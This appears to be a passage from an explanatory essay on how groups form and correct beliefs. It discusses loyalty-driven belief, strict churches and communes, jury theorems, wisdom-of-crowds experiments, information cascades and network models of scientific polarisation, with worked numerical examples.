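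Whether this loyalty benefits someone depends on how much being wrong harms them. A farmer who is wrong about when to plant goes hungry, but a voter who is wrong about the climate suffers little from her own error, because the climate will be the same whatever she thinks. Suppose her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a climate policy, and the right policy is worth £50,000 to her. Voting the wrong way costs her half a penny on average, while disagreeing with her friends may end the friendships. But if ten million voters reason this way, each of them may lose the £50,000.

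Elections are too recent to have shaped human psychology, but a forager's opinion about where the dead go probably also made little difference to her hunting, while losing her allies could have killed her. The argument is much less convincing for beliefs about snakes or poisonous plants, so we should expect people to be more realistic about those.

### Strict churches and long-lived communes

In *Sacrifice and stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) applied similar reasoning to churches that forbid ordinary pleasures or require odd clothes. In his model, each member gets more out of a church when the others take part wholeheartedly, so half-hearted members make it worse for everyone. He showed that rational people could then be better off in a group that imposes stigma and sacrifice.

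Suppose 60 members of a 100-person congregation each give ten hours a month and the other 40 give one hour, for an average of 6.4 hours. If the church then requires dress so strange that the 40 leave, the average rises to 10. If each member's benefit equals the average, those who remain each gain 3.6, and they are better off as long as the burden of wearing the dress is smaller than that gain. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes Iannaccone's summary that potential members must "participate fully or not at all". However, strictness may also make the group worse at finding its errors, because the people it drives away are likely to include those with friends outside and doubts to report.

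Communes are a good test of these ideas because they fall apart if members won't work for one another. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) compared the rules and rituals of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States with how long each commune lasted. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer than those that demanded less, but there was no such difference among secular communes.

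The secular result is a problem for the simplest version of signalling theory. If sacrifice works by keeping out free riders, it should work whatever the members believe. Perhaps people accept a demanding rule more willingly when they think a god requires it. The sociologists Stark and Bainbridge offer another explanation. A secular commune promises a better life now, and members can see whether they are getting it, but a religious one can "postpone potential failure until the next life". On that view, the religious promise holds people together partly because nobody can check it.

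Religious communes used to last longer than secular ones. In an older study of 143 American communes founded before 1900, 63% of the religious communes survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), who cite those figures in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, looked for the same difference among 454 modern communes. Between 1995 and 2000, 86% of the religious communes survived, compared with 78% of the others. But the effect of religion was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for size, age, land ownership and other features. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, were more likely to survive.

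Bader and colleagues go too far in concluding that earlier research had almost always been wrong about religion. Missing data left them with only 233 communes for the full analysis, and they still estimated that religious communes had about 1.5 times the odds of survival, so they could easily have missed a real advantage. Their evidence on costly demands is no clearer. Communes that charged a joining fee had about twice the odds of surviving, and those that pooled income had about half, but neither difference was significant. Fees and shared income are also crude substitutes for the taboos and rituals that Sosis and Bressler counted.

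Even the nineteenth-century result doesn't show that strict rules cause loyalty, since a commune whose members are already devoted can impose rules that would drive people out of a less devoted one. This matters less for signalling theory, because following strict rules can reveal devotion without creating it. It would matter a great deal to a founder who hoped to save a failing commune by adding strict rules, such as a ban on coffee.

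### Professed beliefs and ordinary mistakes

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), doubts that people hold most absurd beliefs very deeply. In 2016 a rumour spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding abused children captive. Many Americans said they believed it, but almost none acted as people normally would on learning of such a crime. Some left the restaurant bad reviews. One man did go there with a rifle to free the children, but he was an exception.

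People can also profess norms they don't follow. Smith describes the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. They probably borrowed the stated preference from neighbours of higher status.

If Mercier is right, beliefs held out of loyalty do less harm than their content suggests, because people keep them away from decisions that matter. This fits a signalling account quite well, since people only need to express a belief visibly to signal loyalty. It fits less well with Williams's claim that social rewards change sincere belief. Psychologists have tried to distinguish signalling from sincere belief by paying partisans for accurate answers. Even beliefs that people rarely act on can still do damage when someone takes them seriously or when many people vote on them.

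A more basic objection is that false beliefs may arise without serving any social purpose. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes a theory that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only with effort, so they easily acquire far-fetched beliefs and struggle to drop them. People also store beliefs in separate fragments, which lets them hold inconsistent ones without noticing. People might then disagree about gods and governments simply because the evidence is remote and they depend on different informants. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett argue that, of the false beliefs a normally working mind produces, only positive illusions, such as an inflated opinion of one's own abilities, are adaptive in themselves.

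The by-product view can probably explain where most strange beliefs come from, but it has more trouble explaining how groups treat them. People who are merely mistaken about a distant matter have no reason to get angry when someone corrects them, or to drop a friend who stops believing. Loyalty better explains such reactions where they occur. Both accounts can be true of the same belief at different times. For example, a man may pick up a rumour by accident and defend it years later because his friends do.

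## When does a group know more than its members?

Ten villagers who have each tested the same well have better evidence about it than ten who all rely on one test. For groups that vote or average their guesses, we can calculate how much difference this makes.

### Majorities

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out how often a majority will be right when a group votes between two answers. His jury theorem assumes that every member has the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above 50%. It also assumes that members' votes are independent, so one member being wrong doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. Under these conditions larger groups are right more often, and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

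Suppose each member is right 60% of the time. In a group of three, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. The majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11, and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

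Copying can destroy much of the gain. Suppose that on half of all questions, all 101 members follow one of them, the leader. The group is then right 60% of the time on those questions and 98% on the rest, or about 79% overall. It does even worse if, on every question, a random half of the members copy the leader, although each member copies just as often as before. When the leader is wrong, only 60% of the other half are right, or 30% of the group, so the leader's mistake nearly always wins the vote. The group is then right 60% of the time, no more often than the leader alone. In a large group, independent members can reliably outvote a mistaken leader only if fewer than about one in six of the others copy him.

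A secret ballot stops members from copying each other's votes, but it does not make the votes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other common causes that push votes in the same direction, including shared evidence, a shared method and the heat in the room. Dietrich and List suggest in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors arguably have this problem in every courtroom. Adding jurors won't help if a lying witness is convincing enough to fool most people.

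Suppose the evidence is straightforward in 75% of cases and misleading in the rest. Each member is right 70% of the time when it is straightforward and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which again averages 60%. A majority vote among 11 members is right about 71% of the time and one among 101 about 75%, but adding more members cannot raise the group's accuracy above 75%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading circumstances, and concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

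People who share an identity often share teachers, news sources and ways of reasoning, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Recruiting more people like themselves does little to correct those mistakes, and better evidence would help more. In the example, a large group would be right almost 88% of the time if its evidence were misleading half as often.

Larger groups can also do worse if the new members are less competent. If someone who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote with two people who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. They would do better to let the expert decide, if they knew who the expert was. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, any sign of competence they go by may mislead them.

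### Averages

Some questions call for a number. At a country fair in 1906, visitors guessed the weight of an ox, and the statistician Francis Galton found that the middle guess of nearly 800 was within 1% of the truth. Guesses that were too high had largely cancelled out guesses that were too low. The diversity prediction theorem describes this cancelling exactly:

squared error of the crowd's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

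The variance is the average squared distance between the members' estimates and the crowd's average, so it measures how much they disagree.

To derive the theorem, call the truth T, one member's estimate x and the crowd's average m. The member's error can be split into two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + (m − T)² + 2(x − m)(m − T)

Averaging over all members eliminates the last term, because m is the crowd's average and x − m therefore averages to zero. The members' average squared error then equals the variance plus the crowd's squared error, and subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

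This is true of any set of numbers, whether or not the members are independent or know anything about the question, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. More disagreement does not always make a crowd more accurate, because someone who joins with a wild guess increases the average error as well as the variance.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 90 and 130. Their average is exactly right. Here are two ways they might then move closer together:

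| | Estimates | Members' average error | Crowd's average | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80, 90, 130 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 90, 95, 115 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| The highest guesser gives way | 85, 90, 95 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

In both cases the members are more accurate on average than they were, but in the last row the crowd is wrong by 10. This agrees with the theorem, since the average squared error (116.7) minus the variance (16.7) is 100, or 10². Influence doesn't harm a crowd's average if everyone gives way equally, but it does if the people who give way most were balancing the errors of the others.

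### What happens when people see each other's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. They gave five estimates for each question and earned more for estimates closer to the truth. Between estimates, they saw the group's average on some questions, everyone's estimates on others, and neither on the rest.

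The ordinary average was a poor summary of these guesses because a few of them were enormous. For the number of murders, the average guess was 838, but the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which gives extreme guesses less weight. For the murders, it was 174.

When students saw one another's estimates, they disagreed much less, but the crowd did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. Even so, these students became more confident than those who did not see others' estimates.

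Lorenz and colleagues concluded that influence had undermined the crowd, but the crowd's error fell slightly. By the diversity prediction theorem, if disagreement shrinks and the crowd's error stays about the same, the members' own errors must have shrunk. The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the data and found that they had. The students therefore had some reason to feel more confident in their own answers. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) replied to Farrell with a warning about "collective tunnel vision". That warning seems most relevant to outsiders who consult the group, since they may mistake similar figures from 12 advisers for 12 separate confirmations.

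In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal, for a prize that depended on accuracy. Those placed in networks of 40 saw only the average guess of the people they were linked to. In some networks everyone had the same number of links, and in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

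Becker's doctoral thesis (2018), which has the same title, reports that disagreement in the equal networks fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the crowd's average fell by 10%, and that of its median (the middle guess) by 12%. The control group's crowd estimates did not improve significantly.

In networks with a central person, disagreement fell by almost the same amount, but whether the crowd became more accurate depended on which way that person pulled it. The error of the crowd's average fell by 43% when they pulled it toward the truth and rose by 19% when they pulled it away. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, therefore considers centralisation the network property that matters most for the wisdom of crowds.

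To explain why equal networks helped, Becker used a simple model of how people revise their estimates:

new estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × average estimate of one's contacts

In an equal network where everyone puts the same weight on their own judgement, the members converge on their original average, so that average becomes neither more nor less accurate. If the more accurate members put more weight on their own judgement, they pull the others towards the truth. This happened in Becker's study, where people with larger errors revised their estimates more, even after Becker controlled for how far their estimates were from the guesses they saw (a partial correlation of 0.25).

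*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes a way to use the same pattern by accounting for who resists influence when combining estimates. But this only works if the people who resist influence know more. In a later experiment, *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2025) found that on political questions, people further from the truth did put less weight on their own estimates, but the correlations were weak, between −0.12 and −0.19. In a group where the most committed members are also the most mistaken, the same process would pull everyone away from the truth.

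### Party labels and one-party groups

In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) studied a question that, unlike the number of sweets in a jar, divides people politically. They showed 2,400 American liberals and conservatives a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice and asked how much ice there would be in 2025. The correct forecast was below the last point on the graph. At the start, about 74% of liberals and 61% of conservatives forecast a value below that point.

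Participants then revised their answers twice, either alone or in networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw the average answer of four others. Some networks also displayed the logos of the Democratic and Republican parties, and others showed the political ideology of those four people. In networks with neither cue, 88.3% of conservatives ended up with the right direction. Guilbeault and colleagues concluded that the logos and ideology labels reduced learning and kept the two sides polarized.

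The results for the size of people's errors are less clear. Conservatives' average error fell by 0.57 million square kilometres without party cues, 0.56 million with logos and 0.57 million with ideologies shown, compared with 0.33 million for conservatives who worked alone. Only the improvement without cues was significantly larger than that of people working alone, but all three networks improved by almost the same amount. Liberals who could see others' ideologies improved at least as much as liberals who could not. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that party symbols stop people from changing sides on a question, but little evidence that they stop people from getting closer to the truth.

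Guilbeault and colleagues also ran five networks of only conservatives and five of only liberals. The liberals did better than liberals working alone, but the conservatives did not do significantly better than conservatives working alone. In the conservative networks, 71.3% ended up with the right direction, 17 percentage points below conservatives in mixed networks without cues. The conservatives seem to have needed to hear from liberals, but five networks is a small sample.

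Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) got a more encouraging result from one-party groups. They asked Democrats and Republicans questions that the two parties tend to answer differently, such as how much unemployment changed under President Obama. Participants could revise their answers after seeing answers from their own party. According to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35% more accurate. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, although neither party saw the other's. Derreumaux (2023), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, likewise found that people's collective estimates on gun policy improved when they saw others' average answers.

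### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Lorenz and colleagues gave great weight to the loss of diversity, while Becker and colleagues looked mainly at error. The results on error are compatible, and Becker and colleagues calculate that the Zurich experiment was too small to reliably detect an improvement of the expected size.

Questions also differ in how people's first guesses are spread. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets from 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on this spread as well as on the structure of the network. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 50, 60, 70, 80 and 240. Their average is 100 but their median is 70, so seeing the average pulls most of them towards the truth. If the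 last guess were 740, the average would be 200, and people who moved all the way to it would overshoot.

Members of one party might be able to correct each other because a numerical answer lets people move a little without conceding anything. Two Republicans who both think unemployment rose under Obama may still disagree about how much, and the better informed of them can pull the other in the right direction. Small moves are harder to see on the sea ice question if one looks only at whether people changed direction, which may be why the conservative networks seemed to learn so little.

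Payment may explain why groups did better in these experiments than they often do elsewhere, but it doesn't explain the differences between the experiments, because participants in all of them had a reason to be accurate. Someone who earns money for the right answer has less reason to give the answer that flatters their party. Participants also couldn't lose a friend over an estimate of unemployment. The experiments therefore show what happens when informational influence operates with very little normative influence, and Becker cautions that groups whose members want to stir up controversy might behave differently.

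Incentives also affect how accurate a group is. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* describes an experiment in which people saw others' answers and earned money either for their own accuracy or for their group's. Those paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average, which made the crowd less accurate, while those paid for the group's accuracy kept more of their differences and did better as a crowd. Caring about the group's success can therefore preserve disagreement, but Deutsch and Gerard's students copied wrong answers much more when they were competing as a team for theatre tickets.

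### Exchanging reasons

In all these networks, people exchanged numbers without explaining them. When people can also give reasons, one member who is right may persuade a mistaken majority, which is impossible in a simple vote.

The Wason selection task, a logic puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, is a good example. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick only the cards needed to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people pick E alone, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

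In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a version of this task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the students working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If the groups had voted, they would have done even worse than individuals. The chance that someone in the group already knew the answer isn't enough to explain the result either. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the task, the chance that at least one of six will do so is only 43% (1 − 0.91⁶). Many groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

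Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) found in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* that people with the right answer to a logic puzzle and a good argument for it could win over others who were more confident. But discussion works unusually well for logic puzzles, because most people recognise the right answer once they hear the explanation. There is no comparable proof of who would make the best mayor or whether a war will end soon. On matters of opinion, talk among like-minded people can produce group polarisation, which a later section discusses.

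Groups are also bad at finding out what only one of their members knows. In "hidden profile" experiments, the best choice becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds separately. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All of them know the same two good things about Anna, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each person prefers Anna at first, although together they know three good things about Ben and only two about Anna. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups talked much more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew, and they were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

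### Forecasting teams

The Good Judgment Project tested whether teamwork helps with questions whose answers can't be proved in advance but eventually become known. From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. A forecast's score was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores were better. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% scored (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while a forecast of 30% scored 0.49.

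*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see others' forecasts, or to discuss the questions online in teams. The teams were the most accurate. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner put the teams' advantage over people working alone at 23% in the first year.

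Random assignment rules out the possibility that better forecasters chose to join teams. It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary committees. The project advised its teams to avoid both deference and rancour, and it regularly published their scores. Most teams in business or politics seldom learn how accurate they were. Their members' careers may also depend on agreeing with the boss, whereas the project's volunteers had little to lose by telling a teammate that his forecast looked too high.

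### The collective brain

Over generations, a community can build up skills that no member could have invented alone. Henrich and others call such a community a "collective brain" and have argued that larger ones should sustain more complex technology. Learners usually fall short of the expert they copy, but occasionally one matches or surpasses that expert. If each learner has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% with 10 learners and 87% with 100. A small community may therefore lose a difficult skill even if everyone wants to keep it.

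Kline and Boyd (2010) looked for this effect in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* by comparing the traditional fishing gear of ten island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Exceptions included the Trobriand Islands, which had about 8,000 people and only 19 kinds of tool. Ten societies are too few to rule out many other explanations.

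An experiment can control for those other explanations. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (Derex, Beugin and colleagues, 2013), men played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then copy each other's designs over 15 rounds. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, made improvements more often and were more likely to keep making both tools.

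Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued against the general theory in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Among hunter-gatherers, tool complexity seems to depend more on environmental risk than on population size. Supporters reply that hunter-gatherers also learn from neighbouring peoples, so a census of one group understates how many people contribute to its tools. This objection to the data is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because people who learn from each other are much harder to count than people who live on an island.

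Larger groups don't always do better in experiments. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 people make paper planes. When participants could study one predecessor's plane, the planes flew further over the generations. There was no improvement when participants could study two or four, even though they had better planes to copy. They may have failed to pick out the best design because they had too much to remember.

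Even if the theory is right, a large population helps only if people are willing to learn from each other. Suppose 100 learners split into ten hostile groups, each with its own expert and too proud to copy any other group's. Each group has an 18% chance of matching its expert, and most groups will lose some skill their neighbours could have taught them.

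## How do contact and trust between members decide what a community learns?

A community whose members willingly learn from one another can still go wrong, even if they all reason correctly and nobody cares about approval.

### Following the people in front

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how rational people who choose in turn can follow each other into a mistake. An information cascade, as this is called, begins when someone's best choice is the same whatever their own evidence suggests. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with an example of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol.

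Suppose farmers are deciding whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each has a private clue, such as a small trial in the garden, that is right 70% of the time. They can see what earlier farmers planted, but not those farmers' clues.

Ann's clue favours the new seed, so she plants it, and everyone can work out what her clue was. If Bob's clue also favours the new seed, he plants it too. If it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob plants the new seed.

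Carol can now calculate how strongly each choice favours the new seed. Ann's choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Bob would plant the new seed with probability 0.85 if it is better (0.7 plus half of 0.3) and 0.65 if it is worse (0.3 plus half of 0.7), so his choice has a ratio of only 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 3.05 to 1 in favour of the new seed. If Carol's own clue is unfavourable, the odds fall to 3.05 × 0.3/0.7, or 1.31 to 1, so she should plant the new seed anyway.

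The next farmer learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have planted the new seed whatever her clue was. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. A thousand farmers may end up planting the new seed because of what Ann and Bob did.

In this example, the line of farmers settles on the worse seed about 25% of the time. A farmer who relied only on his own clue would be wrong 30% of the time, so following others helps a little. But a hundred farmers who told each other their clues would almost certainly find the better seed. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a real case in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

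In theory, cascades are fragile. After a thousand farmers have planted the new seed, the odds in its favour are still only about 3 to 1. One public trial that is right 80% of the time, and so has a likelihood ratio of 4, would reverse those odds if its result went against the seed.

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) asked participants to guess in turn which of two urns the experimenters were drawing from. Each participant saw one private draw and everyone's earlier guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. When the early guesses happened to favour one urn, a cascade usually formed, in which participants followed those guesses even against their own draw. But in a later experiment, reported in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained people's choices much better than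 rational updating did.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments. Participants usually stuck with their own clue even when they would have earned more by following others against it. On average, they went against their clue only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though other economists have disputed how Weizsäcker estimated those odds. The odds that Carol's clue is wrong are 1.31 to 1, so the average participant in her place would have trusted it. That would be a mistake for Carol, but it would help everyone who chooses after her, because her choice would reveal her clue.

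Once a cascade is under way, people seem to have the opposite problem: they follow others too readily. *Fragility of information cascades* reports an experiment in which some participants had better private information than the rest. They should have broken every cascade that their information contradicted, but they broke only a third. The less informed participants also became more willing to follow as the number of identical guesses grew. In theory, the later guesses add nothing because the people making them are copying earlier ones, but participants may have treated each guess as separate evidence.

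If people do count this way, seeing more of each other's choices gives them more chances to count the same evidence twice. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) reports an experiment in which observing others improved people's accuracy twice as much in sparse networks, where each person sees few others, as in dense ones.

### When everyone shares their results

Sharing evidence prevents this kind of cascade, but a group that shares all its evidence can still settle on the worse option. This can happen when people learn about an option only by using it, because once everyone abandons the option, they get no more evidence about it.

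In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Zollman studied this problem with a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Suppose doctors can use an old treatment, which they know works half the time, or a new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor treats several patients with whichever treatment she thinks is better. She then sees her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. Doctors learn nothing from the old treatment's results, since they already know how well it works.

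Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get a slightly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. Once all four have seen both results, the most optimistic researcher has fallen from 66% to 46%, so they all use the old treatment from then on. Both tests would come out this way 16% of the time (0.4²). If the optimist had seen only her own result, she would still have been at 56% and would have run another test.

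Zollman simulated groups of different sizes trying to find the better of two treatments, with 10,000 runs for each network. The sparsest network was a ring, in which each member was in contact with two neighbours, and in the densest everyone was in contact with everyone else. Groups in a ring found the better treatment more often, but took much longer. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed. In four of the five most reliable networks of six, removing any one link would have split the group in two.

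Misleading results do more damage in a dense network because everyone sees them at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed treatment in the fully connected group of six as in the most reliable group. In the experiments on estimating quantities, a central person could pull the whole crowd away from the truth, but here unequal contact was not the main problem.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that this benefit of limited contact occurs only in a narrow range of conditions. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time, against 50% for the old one. Rosenstock and colleagues simulated groups of ten in which each member ran 1,000 trials per round. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage was under 2%, and at 52.5% there was none.

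Large groups also gained little from limiting contact, even when the treatments were almost equally good. With 100 members, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the ring found it in every run, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Limited contact helped most when groups were small, each round produced little data and the two treatments were hard to tell apart. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal treatments also does little harm. If their success rates are 50.1% and 50%, it causes about one extra failure per thousand patients.

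In their preprint, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is milder, but in it they still suggest better solutions, such as requiring more data before anyone gives up on a theory, or having some stubborn researchers keep testing the less popular option.

Simulations on contact networks taken from real life also suggest that groups rarely agree on the wrong option. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), this happened only in isolated cases, when everyone was in contact and the problem was hard. Too little contact caused a different failure. Some random networks broke into separate pieces, and if everyone in a small piece started out sceptical of the better option, they never tested it or heard from anyone who had.

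### Disagreement that lasts long enough

Limited contact and stubbornness both help by prolonging disagreement. Zollman later used the term "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test rival options before they agree. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that anything that prolongs this diversity will improve the solution a group finally agrees on, but delay agreement. They found this pattern in several kinds of model, including some in which people combine earlier inventions into new ones. Even copying mistakes can help, because they create new variants.

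The principle applies to problems that are too hard for one person to solve by trial and error. Climbers looking for the highest peak in fog face such a problem. If they all follow whoever is currently highest, they may end up together on a minor hill. If they spread out first, they have a better chance of finding the highest peak, but they still have to tell each other where it is. When there is only one hill, any climber can find the top alone, and spreading out wastes time.

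Experiments with people have given mixed results. In a game where players combined ingredients into better and better potions, no fully connected group escaped the limits of the path it started on, but more than half of the partially connected groups did. However, a large experiment on another complex task found that fully connected groups did best. Its participants kept trying different things even though they could see everyone's solutions. A follow-up suggested that people notice what their neighbours are exploring and avoid repeating it, which simulated agents usually don't do.

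Conformity can preserve or destroy diversity, depending on why people conform. In one simulation that Smaldino and colleagues review, people looked at a few neighbours' solutions, copied one only if most of that sample agreed on it, and otherwise kept searching alone. This form of conformist learning produced the best solutions to complex problems, because a solution spread only after several people had arrived at it.

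*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2023), a corrected version of an earlier paper, models agents who prefer to do what their neighbours do, other things being equal. A doctor in this position may believe a new treatment is better but use the old one because her colleagues do, so neither she nor they learn any more about the new one. In the model, this pressure to conform generally made the community less likely to reach the right answer and sometimes left it permanently divided.

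The 2018 version of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* discusses another model by Zollman, in which conformity could help because people gathered evidence independently before adopting their neighbours' majority view, much as in Condorcet's jury theorem. It also describes a model by Mohseni and Williams in which people state opinions instead of sharing evidence. Conformity made these statements especially uninformative when everyone was linked to one central person, while people linked in a ring were more likely to say what they thought.

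Distrust of outsiders can also prolong diversity. Smaldino and colleagues cite a simulation of two groups in which a little distrust between them made agreement on a good solution more likely. In another simulation, a dominant group ignored evidence from a marginalised group, which used evidence from both groups. The dominant group explored for longer because it had less evidence, but the marginalised group benefited, finding the right answer more often than it would have without any bias, while the dominant group found it less often.

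### When distrust grows with disagreement

Lyme disease is an infection spread by ticks, and a short course of antibiotics often cures it. The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified the disease in the 1970s. By the 1990s, patients were sending him death threats because he had argued that doctors were diagnosing Lyme disease too often and giving antibiotics to people who didn't need them.

Some Lyme patients remain ill after treatment. A minority of doctors believe these patients have "chronic Lyme", a continuing infection that needs long courses of antibiotics, and cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most doctors, including Steere, attribute the symptoms to earlier damage or to other illnesses, and cite randomised trials in which long courses of antibiotics brought no benefit. Each side can read the other's research but discounts it. Mainstream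 doctors consider their opponents quacks, and their opponents believe industry has corrupted mainstream research.

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, used this case to ask how researchers who share aims and evidence can stay divided. By polarisation they mean a lasting division into opposing beliefs, not the group polarisation that psychologists study. They adapted Zollman's model to groups of 2 to 20 agents who all see everyone's results but trust a result less the further its source's beliefs are from their own.

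Suppose Ian reports a result E to Jill. Her new belief that the new treatment is better (H) is a weighted average of what she would believe if she were certain of the result and what she would believe if she were certain that it had not occurred:

new belief = P(H | E) × P_f(E) + P(H | not E) × (1 − P_f(E))

Here P_f(E) is how confident she is in the result after hearing Ian's report. It is given by:

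P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

P_i(E) is how probable she thought the result was before the report, d is the distance between their beliefs, and m is how quickly distrust grows with distance. If d is 0, she accepts the report completely. Once d × m reaches 1, P_f(E) equals P_i(E), so his report doesn't change her mind.

In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, Ian thinks the new treatment is better with probability 0.6 and Jill with probability 0.3. It works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Ian reports seven successes in ten trials, a result to which Jill had given a probability of about 0.094. If m is 2, then d × m is 0.6, and

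P_f(E) = 1 − 0.6 × 0.906 = 0.457

Jill's belief would be 0.685 if she were certain of the result, and 0.26 if she were certain it had not occurred. Her new belief is therefore 0.457 × 0.685 + 0.543 × 0.26, or about 0.45. Under this formula, Jill always moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the way from her old belief to the one she would hold with full trust. Here she moves 40% of the way from 0.3 to 0.685.

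Ian trusts his own data completely and rises to 0.88. He and Jill have both moved towards the truth, but the gap between their beliefs has grown from 0.3 to 0.43, so his next report will move her only 14% of the way. She may still come to agree with him if his results are good enough. A colleague who started at 0.1 would have ignored Ian from the start.

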